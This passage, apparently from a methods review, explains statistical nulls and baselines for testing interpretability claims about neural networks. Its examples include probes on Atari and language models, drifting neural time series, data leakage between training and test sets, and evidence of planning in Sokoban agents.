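Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network among the draws and keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen threshold. If none of 20 random networks scores as high as the trained network, $p = 1/21 \approx 0.048$. If one does, $p = 2/21 \approx 0.095$. With only one random network, $p$ cannot fall below 0.5, however large the difference in scores.

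The researchers applied the test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat guessing. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the network's input) and remains after passing through random layers.

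The last test concerned a claim that language models contain a map of the world. The researchers predicted the coordinates of places from the activations their names produced in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. The random networks in this test kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the later layers, and their score fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so training the later layers did improve the predictions. But someone who compared the trained model only with guessing would also attribute to those layers geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

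### Testing 512 units at once

Suppose an auditor tests each of 512 units in a Breakout agent for a relationship with the ball's position, at the 0.05 threshold. About $512 \times 0.05 \approx 26$ units would pass by chance alone. If 40 pass, some of the relationships may be real, but the results don't show which. If a paper presents only the five most impressive units, all five could be chance findings.

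The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives $0.05/512 \approx 0.0001$. This makes even one false positive unlikely. But in the test above, $p$ cannot fall below $1/(B+1)$, so no unit could pass unless the auditor ran at least 10,239 random networks.

Comparing the trained network's best unit with the best unit in each random network takes less compute. The auditor records the highest score among the 512 units in each random network and counts how many of these maxima reach the trained network's highest score. Each network then has the same number of chances to produce a high-scoring unit, and 20 random networks are enough to reach $p = 0.048$. The result supports a claim about the trained network's strongest unit and any of its other units that beat nearly all of the maxima.

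Testing each layer also adds to the number of tests. Zhang's tables give the best layer for each quantity. This choice matters little with 10,000 frames and differences as large as 0.85 against 0, but it can produce a false finding when there is little data and the effect is weak. The auditor can avoid this by choosing the layer on one part of the data and reporting its score on another.

All of these p-values are also valid only if the auditor has counted the independent observations correctly, which is difficult when the data are successive frames of a game.

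### Readable features in random transformers

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features they haven't specified in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. Researchers then look at what activates each feature and describe it, for example as "words about the sea".

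In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A separate language model wrote a description of each sampled feature and used it to judge which words had activated the feature. The researchers scored these judgements by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

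The trained and random versions of the largest model had overlapping scores. As a negative control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent representation. The score then fell almost to chance, which shows that the measure can detect a complete lack of structure. But it often fails to distinguish learned features from structure already in the text.

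Counting how many different words activated each feature did separate the trained model from the random networks. In the random networks, most features responded to one word or a few at every depth, while features in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average score for the descriptions is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders find something in trained models, but they do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing there.

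Heap and colleagues' result for language models may not carry over to game-playing agents. Earlier work on chess transformers found that sparse autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because a rare word often corresponds to a concept, so even a random network receives input already divided into meaningful pieces. No single piece or square identifies a chess concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others.

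### Which null answers which question

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several nulls besides random weights. An auditor should choose a null based on which alternative explanation must be ruled out to support the claim.

| Null | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Architecture and input | Did training make the quantity easier to decode? |
| Shuffled labels | Trained network and its activations | Is the score higher than fitting noise would give? |
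| Raw input | Frames and true labels | Is the quantity easier to decode from the network than from the pixels? |
| Rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Does the finding belong to particular units? |
| Early checkpoint | Architecture and the same training run | Did the property appear later in training? |

Rotating the activations mixes the units together without losing information. A linear probe like Zhang's would get exactly the same score, because applying the same rotation to its weights gives the same predictions. Rotation is therefore a good null for testing whether unit 37 encodes the ball, but it can't test whether the layer as a whole does.

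Software often provides only one of these nulls. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldModelLens, a tool that runs the same probes on many kinds of world model, including IRIS. The tool reports significance from a permutation test, which shuffles the labels. A random network whose filters preserve the paddle's position would easily pass that test.

Comparison with a random-weight network can be too strict a test. If a probe decodes the paddle's position equally well from a random network and a trained one, the trained agent may still depend on that position for every move. The result rules out only the claim that training made the position easier to decode.

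An untrained network can also be too weak a baseline. Almost any training on Breakout frames, including training to reconstruct the picture, will change how well the ball can be decoded. Decoding the ball more accurately from an agent than from an untrained network therefore does not show that the agent learned the ball's position because it helps to win. A better comparison would be a network of the same design trained on the same frames for another purpose.

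"Random weights" can also mean several things. Heap and colleagues tried both the models' actual starting weights and new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The second kind gave results closer to the trained model's, possibly because the size of the weights affects how activations grow from layer to layer. They also acknowledge the more basic objection that a random network still performs a computation, which may preserve or even sharpen the structure of its input. A sparse autoencoder that finds this structure has described the network correctly, but it would be a mistake to attribute the structure to learning.

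Some findings do pass a comparison with random networks. *Reason to Play* (2026) used the activations of language models to predict the brain activity of people playing video games, and trained models predicted it 6.4 to 6.9 times as well as random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applied a method for finding readable features to random copies of three language models. Of 175 candidate features, 11 reached the threshold in one model and none did in the other two.

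### A probe with suitable baselines

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied a language model, Qwen3-8B, that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. The model can write out its reasoning first. They asked whether it had already decided before the reasoning began, which would make the written reasoning a justification after the fact.

Some conversations obviously call for a contribution, so a probe could predict the decision from the topic alone. Mendi and Bent therefore trained a simple classifier on only the words of the conversation. It reached an AUROC of 0.631, and the probe on the model's activations before the reasoning reached 0.664, with overlapping error ranges. The activations therefore added little to what the text already predicted, although the probe's score would have looked like evidence of an early decision if compared only with 0.5.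 At the end of the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976.

They also compared the model with a version trained to answer without reasoning, which works as a positive control for early decisions. In that version, a probe at the same point reached 0.997, against 0.621 for the text.

The examples where the model should speak came from different source material than many of the silent ones, so a probe could succeed by recognising the source. To control for this, the researchers repeated the test within groups of similar conversations. They also chose layers using only the training data and trained probes on shuffled labels for comparison. With five types of conversation, guessing should give 20% accuracy, but probes trained on shuffled types got about 29%, so 29% was the baseline.

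The listed controls do not include a random-weight baseline. The claim about early decisions hardly needs one, since the text classifier already accounts for most of the score. The 0.976 result is harder to interpret because by then the model has written its reasoning, which may state the decision outright, while the text classifier received only the original conversation. Mendi and Bent warn about this problem for a related probe, and giving the classifier the written reasoning as well would show how much it matters here. The early result also depends on the format, since the activations gave a modest signal beyond the text in full conversations, unlike in the shortened ones.

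### Several explanations for the same measurements

The Atari probes could fail in all four of the ways that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes. These include estimation error, since the score for the ball might change with another training run. Another is misspecification, where a linear probe is the wrong kind of description. This might be the case in one of DIAMOND's later layers, where a linear probe scored −0.27 and a nonlinear one 0.91. A third is a mismatch between measurement and claim, which would occur if a report took a probe's ability to find the ball to mean that IRIS tracks it.

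The paper uses the term non-identifiability for cases where several explanations fit the evidence equally well. Collecting more of the same evidence does not resolve the ambiguity. In Pong, for example, a probe might decode the ball's height from the ball itself or from the opponent's paddle. A million more frames in which the two move together would not show which one the probe uses, but a few hundred frames with the paddle frozen would.

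Interventions can leave the same ambiguity. Suppose two units in a network both store the ball's position, and the next layer can work with either. Removing either one alone changes nothing. If an auditor looks for the smallest part of the network that is enough to produce the behaviour, either unit qualifies, so two auditors could publish different answers, each supported by a correct experiment. The paper calls this overdetermination and recommends a wider range of interventions. Here, an auditor could give the units conflicting positions and see which one the agent follows.

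When several explanations fit the available evidence, the researchers recommend reporting all of them. They do not expect this of exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses.

### World models as a place to test robots

Even a faultless probe would show only that a world model represents the current state, but people build these models to predict what happens next. In robotics, developers can use a world model to test a policy before trying it on a real machine. They usually judge such a model by whether policies that succeed more often in reality also succeed more often in the model.

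In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined whether the models also reproduce failures accurately. In their main experiment, they ran five robot policies on 20 simulated two-armed tasks, 50 times each, and repeated the runs inside seven world models. They labelled each failure's type and the stage where it happened. They also ran the original simulator a second time to see how well two runs agree when nothing has changed.

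DW05 matched the simulator's success rates best, but only roughly, with a correlation of 0.597 across policies. The other models' correlations ranged from −0.307 to 0.260. For the stages at which policies failed, DW05's correlation was 0.052, so its results give almost no information about which policies fail at which stage. Repeated simulator runs had correlations of 0.942 for success rates and 0.903 for failure stages, so random variation explains little of DW05's lower correlations.

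In one task, a robot has to pick up blocks and arrange them by size. One policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of simulator runs and while placing it in 16%. In a world model called DreamDojo, it failed while grasping in 6% of runs and while placing in 46%. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would try to improve the robot's placing when the main problem was its grasping.

The researchers also looked for small changes to a scene that made a policy much less reliable. When they turned a bottle from −60° to −80°, one policy's success rate in the simulator fell from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, the models underestimated the size of the change in 95.2% of comparisons. That figure is high partly because the researchers kept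 only pairs with a large change in the simulator, so even random guesses would usually be too small. This selection has less effect on how often the models predict the right direction of change. The best model for each kind of scene change got the direction right in 59% to 76% of cases, while repeated simulator runs agreed on it in at least 95%.

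## Units that seem to encode value: false positives from correlated time steps

An agent's value estimate and the activity of many units in its network usually change gradually over an episode. Two quantities that change slowly can correlate strongly over a recording even if they are unrelated. The correlation will then appear statistically significant if every frame is counted as a separate observation. This error produced the tiny p-value for enemy distance in Amidar.

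The best-documented case comes from neuroscience, where researchers disagree over whether neurons in one part of the brain encode action values. The studies used animals and simulated neurons, not artificial agents.

### Action-value neurons

The striatum is a region deep in the brain that is involved in learning from reward. In a typical experiment, an animal chooses repeatedly between two actions, and the chance of reward for each stays fixed for a block of trials and then changes. Researchers often model the animal's learning with Q-learning. When the animal picks action $i$ and receives reward $R$ (1 or 0), the value of that action moves towards the reward:

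$$Q_i(t+1) = Q_i(t) + \alpha\,\big(R(t) - Q_i(t)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The other action's value stays the same. Researchers estimate both values from the animal's choices and rewards, then fit each neuron's spike count to them by regression. If exactly one of the two values has a significant coefficient, they call the cell an action-value neuron. Several prominent studies had reported that 10% to 40% of striatal neurons were of this type.

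Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied this method to neurons that could not encode the values. They simulated a learner in sessions that each had four blocks and a total of about 174 trials. They also simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk, changing by a small random amount on each trial, and paired each neuron with a randomly chosen session. They paired recordings of real neurons from unrelated experiments with sessions in the same way.

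| Neurons | Classified as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated, firing follows one action value | 42% |
| Simulated, firing follows a random walk | 42% |
| Monkey motor cortex, unrelated experiment | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, unrelated experiment | 23% |
| Rat basal ganglia, paired with simulated values | 43% |
| Expected by chance | just under 10% |

The method flagged random walks as action-value neurons as often as it flagged neurons that really followed an action value. Doubling the number of blocks did not reduce these false positives. With more trials, weaker correlations count as significant under the standard test, but the correlations produced by random walks do not get weaker, so the false positive rate can rise.

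Two earlier groups had tried to correct for false positives caused by temporal correlations. One shuffled spike counts within each block, and the other added the neuron's spikes on previous trials to the regression. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that both methods still identified unrelated neurons as encoding value.

### Why drifting series correlate

A drifting series makes only a few independent movements in a recording. Suppose a neuron's firing rate and the value of an action both rise steadily over a session. Each could have risen or fallen, so even if they were unrelated, they had a 50% chance of moving in the same direction, whether the session lasted 200 trials or 2,000.

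The effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of independent observations that would leave the same uncertainty about a correlation. Let $a$ and $b$ be the lag-one autocorrelations of the two series, meaning the correlation of each with itself one step earlier. If each value depends on the past only through the value just before it, the autocorrelations at a lag of $k$ steps are $a^k$ and $b^k$. For two unrelated series of length $n$, the variance of the sample correlation $r$ is then approximately

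$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(1 + 2\sum_{k\ge 1} a^k b^k\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+ab}{1-ab}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}.$$

If either $a$ or $b$ is zero, $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $n$, so drift in only one of the series does no harm.

Suppose an auditor records 1,000 successive frames and finds a correlation of 0.15 between a unit and the agent's value estimate. If the frames were independent, the standard error would be $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.032$, and the correlation would be 4.7 standard errors from zero ($p \approx 0.000002$). But with $a = b = 0.95$, the effective sample size is

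$$n_{\text{eff}} = 1000 \times \frac{1 - 0.9025}{1 + 0.9025} \approx 51.$$

The standard error is then 0.14, and the correlation is only 1.1 standard errors from zero ($p \approx 0.28$).

If the auditor tests 512 such units, none related to value, and treats the frames as independent, about two thirds will pass the 0.05 threshold. More than a third will pass even with a Bonferroni correction, which does not account for the dependence between frames.

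The formula is less reliable when noise hides slow drift. Suppose drift makes up only 20% of a unit's variance and has a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.99, while the rest is independent noise on each frame. The unit's overall lag-one autocorrelation is then only about 0.2. With $b = 0.95$ for the value estimate, the formula gives an effective sample size of 683 out of 1,000, whereas using the true autocorrelations at every lag gives 137.

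Those autocorrelations are also difficult to estimate from the data, and a pure random walk has no stable effective sample size. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein point out that the relevant autocorrelations span tens of trials, and that estimates from a few hundred trials are substantially biased.

### Mouse neurons and the price of Bitcoin

Shuffling the time steps of one series is an unreliable way to test a correlation without a formula, because it destroys the drift. The shuffled series has hundreds of independent movements where the original had a few, so it rarely correlates strongly with anything. Any pair of drifting series looks exceptional by comparison.

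*Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (Meijer, 2021) demonstrated false positives from correlated time steps using public recordings of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice. Meijer compared each neuron's firing rate, minute by minute, with the price of Bitcoin at the time of the recording. The correlation was significant for 70.5% of the neurons, and for 34.7% after a Bonferroni correction. With random numbers in place of prices, it was significant for 4.9%. Removing the slow trend from the prices sharply reduced the number of significant neurons, while removing the faster fluctuations slightly increased it.

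When tested against shuffled prices, 41.5% of neurons were still significant. Shuffling assumes that time steps are independent, as the standard test does, so the two methods should give nearly the same result. The drop from about 70% may only mean that Meijer's p-value counted correlations in one direction. Testing each neuron against stretches of price data from other dates lowered the figure to 5.6%, because those prices also drift.

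### Nulls that keep the drift

*Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) defines a correlation between two time series as a relationship that holds across repeats of an experiment, not across the time points of one session. By this definition, one long recording is close to a single observation. Harris simulated sessions of 200 trials with ten drifting neurons and an unrelated behavioural variable, and a standard regression test was significant in all 1,000 simulations.

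Session permutation pairs the neural data from each session with the behaviour from another. This removes the link between the two series but keeps the drift in each. Harris recommends at least five sessions, which can be paired in 120 ways. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had proposed a version of this test for single neurons. It flagged about 10% of their random-walk neurons, as expected by chance, but found only 29% of the true action-value neurons. When they applied it to earlier recordings from rat basal ganglia, the share of apparent action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. Chance alone would produce about 2% at the threshold they used, if the two tests on each neuron were independent.

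The pseudosession method requires a variable that the experimenter has randomised, such as the order of the blocks. The experimenter draws new sequences by the same random rule and checks whether the neurons predict the real sequence better than the invented ones. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives the example of an electrode that drifts away from a neuron after 100 trials. If those trials happened to form one block, standard statistics would show a strong relationship between the neuron and the block. The pseudosession method would avoid this false positive because invented sequences would often match the loss of signal just as well.

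Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also proposed designing the experiment to remove the drift. The animal sees a colour that indicates which pair of reward probabilities applies, and the colours appear in random order. In simulations, regressing spike counts on these probabilities identified 59% of true action-value neurons and wrongly flagged 8.5% of random walks. Regressing on values estimated from behaviour instead brought the false positives back, because those estimates still change slowly.

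A shift test slides one series along the other. In a circular shift, whatever runs off the end reappears at the beginning, which creates a jump if the two ends do not match. Harris found many more false positives with it than with a linear shift, which discards the ends. Circular shifts also need long recordings. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) explains that a small shift leaves a strongly autocorrelated signal almost unchanged, and that recordings shorter than a few minutes do not allow enough large shifts. The linear shift flagged under 3% of Harris's unrelated pairs, but it requires one series to be stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over time. In *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020), Harris shows that the safe version of the test has half the power of an approximate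 one.

The table sets out how these methods would apply to an agent, with episodes in place of sessions.

| Method | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling whole episodes | Several comparable episodes | Misses real effects if every episode follows the same course; misleads if episodes come from different agents or settings |
| Simulated sessions | A variable that the auditor randomised | Not available for quantities that depend on the agent's own behaviour, unless the auditor can model them accurately |
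| Circular shift | A long series without a trend, with matching ends | Trends, jumps at the join, short episodes |
| Linear shift | One stationary series | Trends in both series; weak effects |
| Splitting train and test by episode | Many different episodes | Trends common to all episodes; the same level in both sets |

### The reply from defenders of action-value neurons

In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) reanalysed recordings from 383 sessions with 27 rats in their earlier studies. They used session permutation, pseudosessions and two kinds of phase randomisation. Phase randomisation scrambles the timing of a neuron's fluctuations but preserves how much of its activity is slow or fast. On simulated neurons unrelated to value, all four tests gave about 5% false positives.

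On the real data, pseudosessions and both kinds of phase randomisation detected more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every rat brain area except the dorsolateral striatum. Session permutation detected fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including other parts of the striatum.

Shin and colleagues argue that session permutation was too strict for their experiment. The better option always switched sides between blocks, and the blocks were of similar length, so action values in different sessions tended to rise and fall together or move in opposite directions. A neuron that really followed value in its own session would therefore also correlate with value in other sessions.

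This is a reasonable objection, and it makes the positive results from session permutation more convincing. The results from phase randomisation are weaker evidence. The simulated neurons used to check that method fluctuated around a fixed average. When Harris tested it on neurons that could shift to a new level partway through a session, it produced many false positives. Shin and colleagues also used a binomial test to decide whether an area had more action-value neurons than expected by chance. That test assumes that neurons are independent, but neurons recorded in the same session can drift together.

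The two groups analysed different recordings, so both could be right about their own data. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein claimed only that nobody had yet established action-value coding in the striatum. Researchers continue to report such coding. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* describes striatal neurons in mice whose responses varied with action values after stimulation of dopamine neurons. Those values also came from a Q-learning model, so the strength of the evidence again depends on the null used to test it.

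### Policy mistaken for value

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein identified a second problem, which would remain even without drift. They simulated a learner that used REINFORCE to directly adjust its probability of choosing each action, without computing values. They also simulated neurons whose activity followed this probability. The standard method classified 38% of these neurons as action-value neurons.

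The probability of choosing action 1 tends to rise with $Q_1$ and fall with $Q_2$, so a neuron that encodes this probability correlates with both. But spike counts are noisy, so often only one correlation reaches significance, and the method treats the other as absent. Adding the animal's actual choice to the regression barely helped, and 36% of the neurons were still misclassified.

One proposed solution is to regress the spike count on the sum $Q_1+Q_2$ and the difference $Q_1-Q_2$, using randomised reward probabilities as the values. A policy neuron's activity should correlate only with the difference, while the activity of a neuron that encodes $Q_1$ should correlate with both. The sum and difference are uncorrelated if the two values have equal variance. Requiring both correlations to be significant classified 5% of policy neurons and 32% of action-value neurons as encoding action values.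 In the recordings that Shin and colleagues analysed, many neurons responded to a mixture of these quantities, which makes it hard to assign each neuron a single role.

*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a Pong agent that played expertly with only three active units in one layer. Unit 54 had a correlation of 0.516 with value and barely differed between the agent's actions. Removing it cut the score from 19.4 to 7.4. The paper concludes that the unit encodes value and does not distinguish between actions.

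The ablation suggests the opposite. The PPO agent's value output guides training but does not affect its moves afterward. If the researchers removed the unit from the trained agent, the score could fall only because the unit also affected the choice of action. It may do so in combination with the other two units, an effect that measuring one unit at a time would miss. Unit 42, which the paper assigns mainly to action selection, had almost the same correlation with value, at 0.513.

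### Test frames that resemble training frames

Autocorrelation can also inflate the accuracy of probes when the test frames come from the same episodes as the training frames, because each test frame then has near-copies in the training set. For example, if frame 57 of an episode is in the training set and frame 58 is in the test set, their activations and labels are almost the same. A probe with many weights can memorize the answer for frame 57 and repeat it for frame 58.

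Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, found a false positive from correlated time steps while studying world models that predict an embedding, or numerical summary, of the next frame. A single frame without motion blur looks the same whether an object is moving left or right, so its embedding generally cannot reveal velocity. Yet when the researchers assigned frames to training and test sets at random, a velocity probe scored an $R^2$ of about 0.86. After they caught the error and split the data by episode, velocity probes scored just below zero on four benchmark tasks, while position probes on the same embeddings, which served as a positive control, scored 0.94 to 0.98.

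Leakage can also change which layer looks best. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) used activations from the language model GPT2-XL to predict recorded brain activity. The middle layers did best when the training and test data came from separate stretches of the recording, but the pattern reversed when the researchers split the data at random. Across layers, scores from the two kinds of split had correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 in two experiments. With random splits, even a model with no information about language scored extremely well using only which samples came from the same passage and how close together they were.

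Dividing each recording into an earlier and a later part is not enough to remove the effect of correlated time steps. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) tested a network that separates the surface colours in a picture from the lighting. The network scored 17.65 decibels with randomly assigned frames, 17.28 when the test frames came later in the same scenes, and 16.16 on new scenes. Splitting by time removed only about a quarter of the inflation, because characters, materials and lighting persist through a scene. Similarly, in 92% of Harris's simulations, drifting neurons appeared to predict an unrelated drifting behavioural variable even when the test trials formed continuous blocks of the same session.

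Some recent studies of agents avoid this error by assigning each episode entirely to either training or testing. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) does this when probing a recurrent agent for the hidden state of its task, and *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) does it when probing a robot policy.

### Learning agents that never met

Few studies have measured false positives from drift in artificial agents. The most direct is *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026). It used transfer entropy, which measures how much one agent's last action helps predict another agent's next action, beyond what the second agent's own last action predicts. The two agents in each pair came from separate training runs, so they could not have influenced each other.

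The agents trained for 12,000 rounds of either a social dilemma or a coordination game. They acted at random at first and explored gradually less, so the frequency of each action drifted. The researchers tested 2,000 pairs per game against shuffled action sequences.

| Test | Social dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling all rounds | 100% | 99.95% |
| Circular shift | 100% | 98.2% |
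| Only rounds after exploration had levelled off | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Shuffling within 32 blocks of training time | 5.25% | 5.50% |

Giving each agent its own exploration schedule made no difference. The error also occurred with DQN agents, which use neural networks. The full-length test flagged all 200 pairs. When exploration was constant, it still flagged 44%, probably because learning itself changes how often an agent takes each action.

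Shuffling within blocks works because action frequencies change little within 375 rounds, so the shuffled series keeps most of the drift. With only four blocks, the false positive rate was 78%. The random-walk neurons' firing kept drifting inside each block, which may also explain why shuffling their spike counts within blocks failed.

In a social dilemma with four learners instead of one, the method wrongly flagged 9.8% of unrelated pairs. It can also miss real influence that acts slowly. In one test, it detected such influence in 43% of pairs, compared with 58% when applied only to the later rounds.

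The study examined the actions of agents during training, not the activations of a trained agent. Applying its results, or those from neuroscience, to probes on rollouts is therefore an inference. The statistical argument applies to time series from both neurons and network units, but the false positive rate will depend on how strongly the units and the target drift.

### Testing a value unit on an agent's rollouts

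The simplest way to test whether a unit in a CoinRun agent follows the expected return is to run 1,000 levels and take one frame from each at a random time. The frames are then independent, so the ordinary test is valid for this one network. Neuroscientists can rarely do this because they can't run an animal through a thousand sessions. If an auditor needs whole episodes, shuffling which episode's unit activity is paired with which episode's expected return preserves the drift within each episode. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) uses this approach for control problems, and notes that the test is only approximate when a system's outputs affect its later states. Game episodes also vary in length, so the auditor has to cut each pair to the length of the shorter episode.

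Neither approach shows that the unit encodes value. In an ordinary level, the expected return and the number of elapsed steps both rise as the character runs towards the coin. A unit that only counts steps would therefore correlate with value across 1,000 independent frames, and a probe would find the same relationship in new episodes. Shuffling whole episodes guards against this error because the trend appears in every level and so also appears in the null distribution. But it would also miss a true value unit whose activity followed the same course in every level, an objection Shin and colleagues raised to session permutation.

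The auditor can distinguish units that encode value from units that track elapsed time by starting the character at random distances from the coin, so that elapsed time no longer predicts the expected return. The randomised reward probabilities rely on the same logic. Comparing the agent with an untrained network, the null for effects of training, would not make this distinction, because the untrained network's activations also drift as the background scrolls past.

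## Planning inside a Sokoban agent: a finding that survived repeated tests

A claim about an agent's internals is more credible when several different methods support it. The best-studied example in deep reinforcement learning concerns agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game. In 2019, researchers inferred from behaviour that one kind of agent plans its moves. Later studies decoded what looks like a plan from inside such agents, found that editing it changed the agents' behaviour to match, and traced some of the connections that build it. The studies disagree on some points, including what counts as planning.

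### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a character pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each box stands on a target. The character can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and an eight-by-eight playable area. A greedy player often puts the first box on the nearest target and blocks the way to the other targets.

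Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, designed a recurrent network for such games, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its training was "model-free", meaning that they didn't give it the rules, a search procedure or a separate network for predicting what will happen. The network's memory is a stack of grids with the same layout as the board. In the version later researchers studied, each of three layers has 32 such grids, or channels, so every square of the board has 32 numbers in each layer. Small filters update each square's numbers mainly from its immediate neighbours. The network makes three passes, called ticks, through its three layers before each move.

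### Planning inferred from behaviour

Guez and colleagues judged whether an agent was a planner by its behaviour, without requiring it to contain an explicit model of the game. They looked for three signs: coping with new situations, learning from little data, and making good use of extra thinking time. After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for a large conventional network and 56% for one whose design imitates a planning algorithm. When the researchers raised the number of boxes from four to seven, the DRC's performance fell by only 3.5%.

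In a test of thinking time, the trained agents had to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The DRC then solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

Good heuristics could explain the high scores, but they less easily explain why the agent does better after standing still, because nothing on the board changes during those steps. The agent could be using the steps to plan, but a recurrent network might also improve after a pause because its memory takes a few steps to settle. Telling planning apart from settling requires looking inside the network.

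### Two quantities on every square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC, which solved 97.3% of new levels. They guessed that it stored a plan as a map of the board, and they defined two quantities for each square. The agent approach direction is the direction the agent will move when it next steps onto the square. The box push direction is the direction the agent will next push a box off the square. Each quantity can be up, down, left, right or never. Both describe the future, so the researchers could label the squares only after an episode ended.

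Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each label from the 32 activations at the same square. Each probe has 160 weights, too few to solve a level by itself. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would have high accuracy. The researchers therefore computed an F1 score for each of the five labels and averaged them, which gives that probe at most 0.2.

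As a baseline, they trained the same probes on the raw observation, which lists what stands on each square. Averaging their scores for the individual labels gives the following results for the second layer.

| Input to the probe | Agent direction, one square | Agent direction, 3×3 squares | Box direction, one square | Box direction, 3×3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's activations | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
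| Raw observation | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline had little chance of succeeding because its input is only the contents of that square, which don't show where the other walls and targets are. Adding the eight neighbouring squares makes the comparison fairer and roughly doubles the baseline's score, but it still scores far below the probe trained on the agent's activations. That probe improves little with the extra squares, which suggests that each square's part of the plan is stored in the activations at that square.

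An untrained DRC would have been a more demanding baseline than the raw observation, since random filters also mix information from neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues did probe the agent at 50 points early in training and found that the scores rose quickly. However, the labels describe the agent's own future moves, and a barely trained agent moves erratically, which may partly explain its low scores.

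The same approach produced little evidence that the agent stores its plan as a list of actions, one for each future step. Probes for such a list had 10,240 weights and took a whole layer as input, but they only slightly outperformed probes of the raw observation. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent doesn't plan in this way, although the result is evidence only against a list that a linear probe can read.

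At about the same time, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a separately trained DRC in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, using probes adapted from those of Bush and colleagues. On levels from the hardest set, their box probe had an F1 score of 0.86 and predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

### Plans that improve while the agent waits

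If the decoded map is a plan, it should become more accurate while the agent stands still. Bush and colleagues forced their agent to wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the map increasingly matched the agent's later moves over those ticks.

They also built levels in which a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target seals the corridor. The agent needed more waiting steps to avoid this mistake when the corridor was longer. To solve at least half the levels, it needed no waiting for corridors of 2 squares, one step for 4 squares, two for 10 and three for 14. The decoded route grew backwards from the far end, and the agent's plan for the first box changed once the route reached the entrance. If waiting only gave the agent's memory time to settle, there would be no obvious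 reason for longer corridors to require more of it.

Another of their arguments is weaker. Across the early training checkpoints, the agents whose maps were easier to decode also gained more from waiting. But both quantities rise during training, so they could be correlated even if neither affects the other.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that the agent also gives itself extra time to think. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. They call this behaviour pacing. On medium levels, they recorded 13,702 of these cycles, most of which began within the first five steps. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, when the agent was about to walk in a circle, they made it stand still for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed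 the same path as it had after the cycle for at least 30 steps.

They also trained agents that could choose to do nothing for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the agents did nothing, while the total number of steps they spent in cycles, including standing still, stayed roughly constant. This is what one would expect if the agents go through most of these cycles to get more time to compute.

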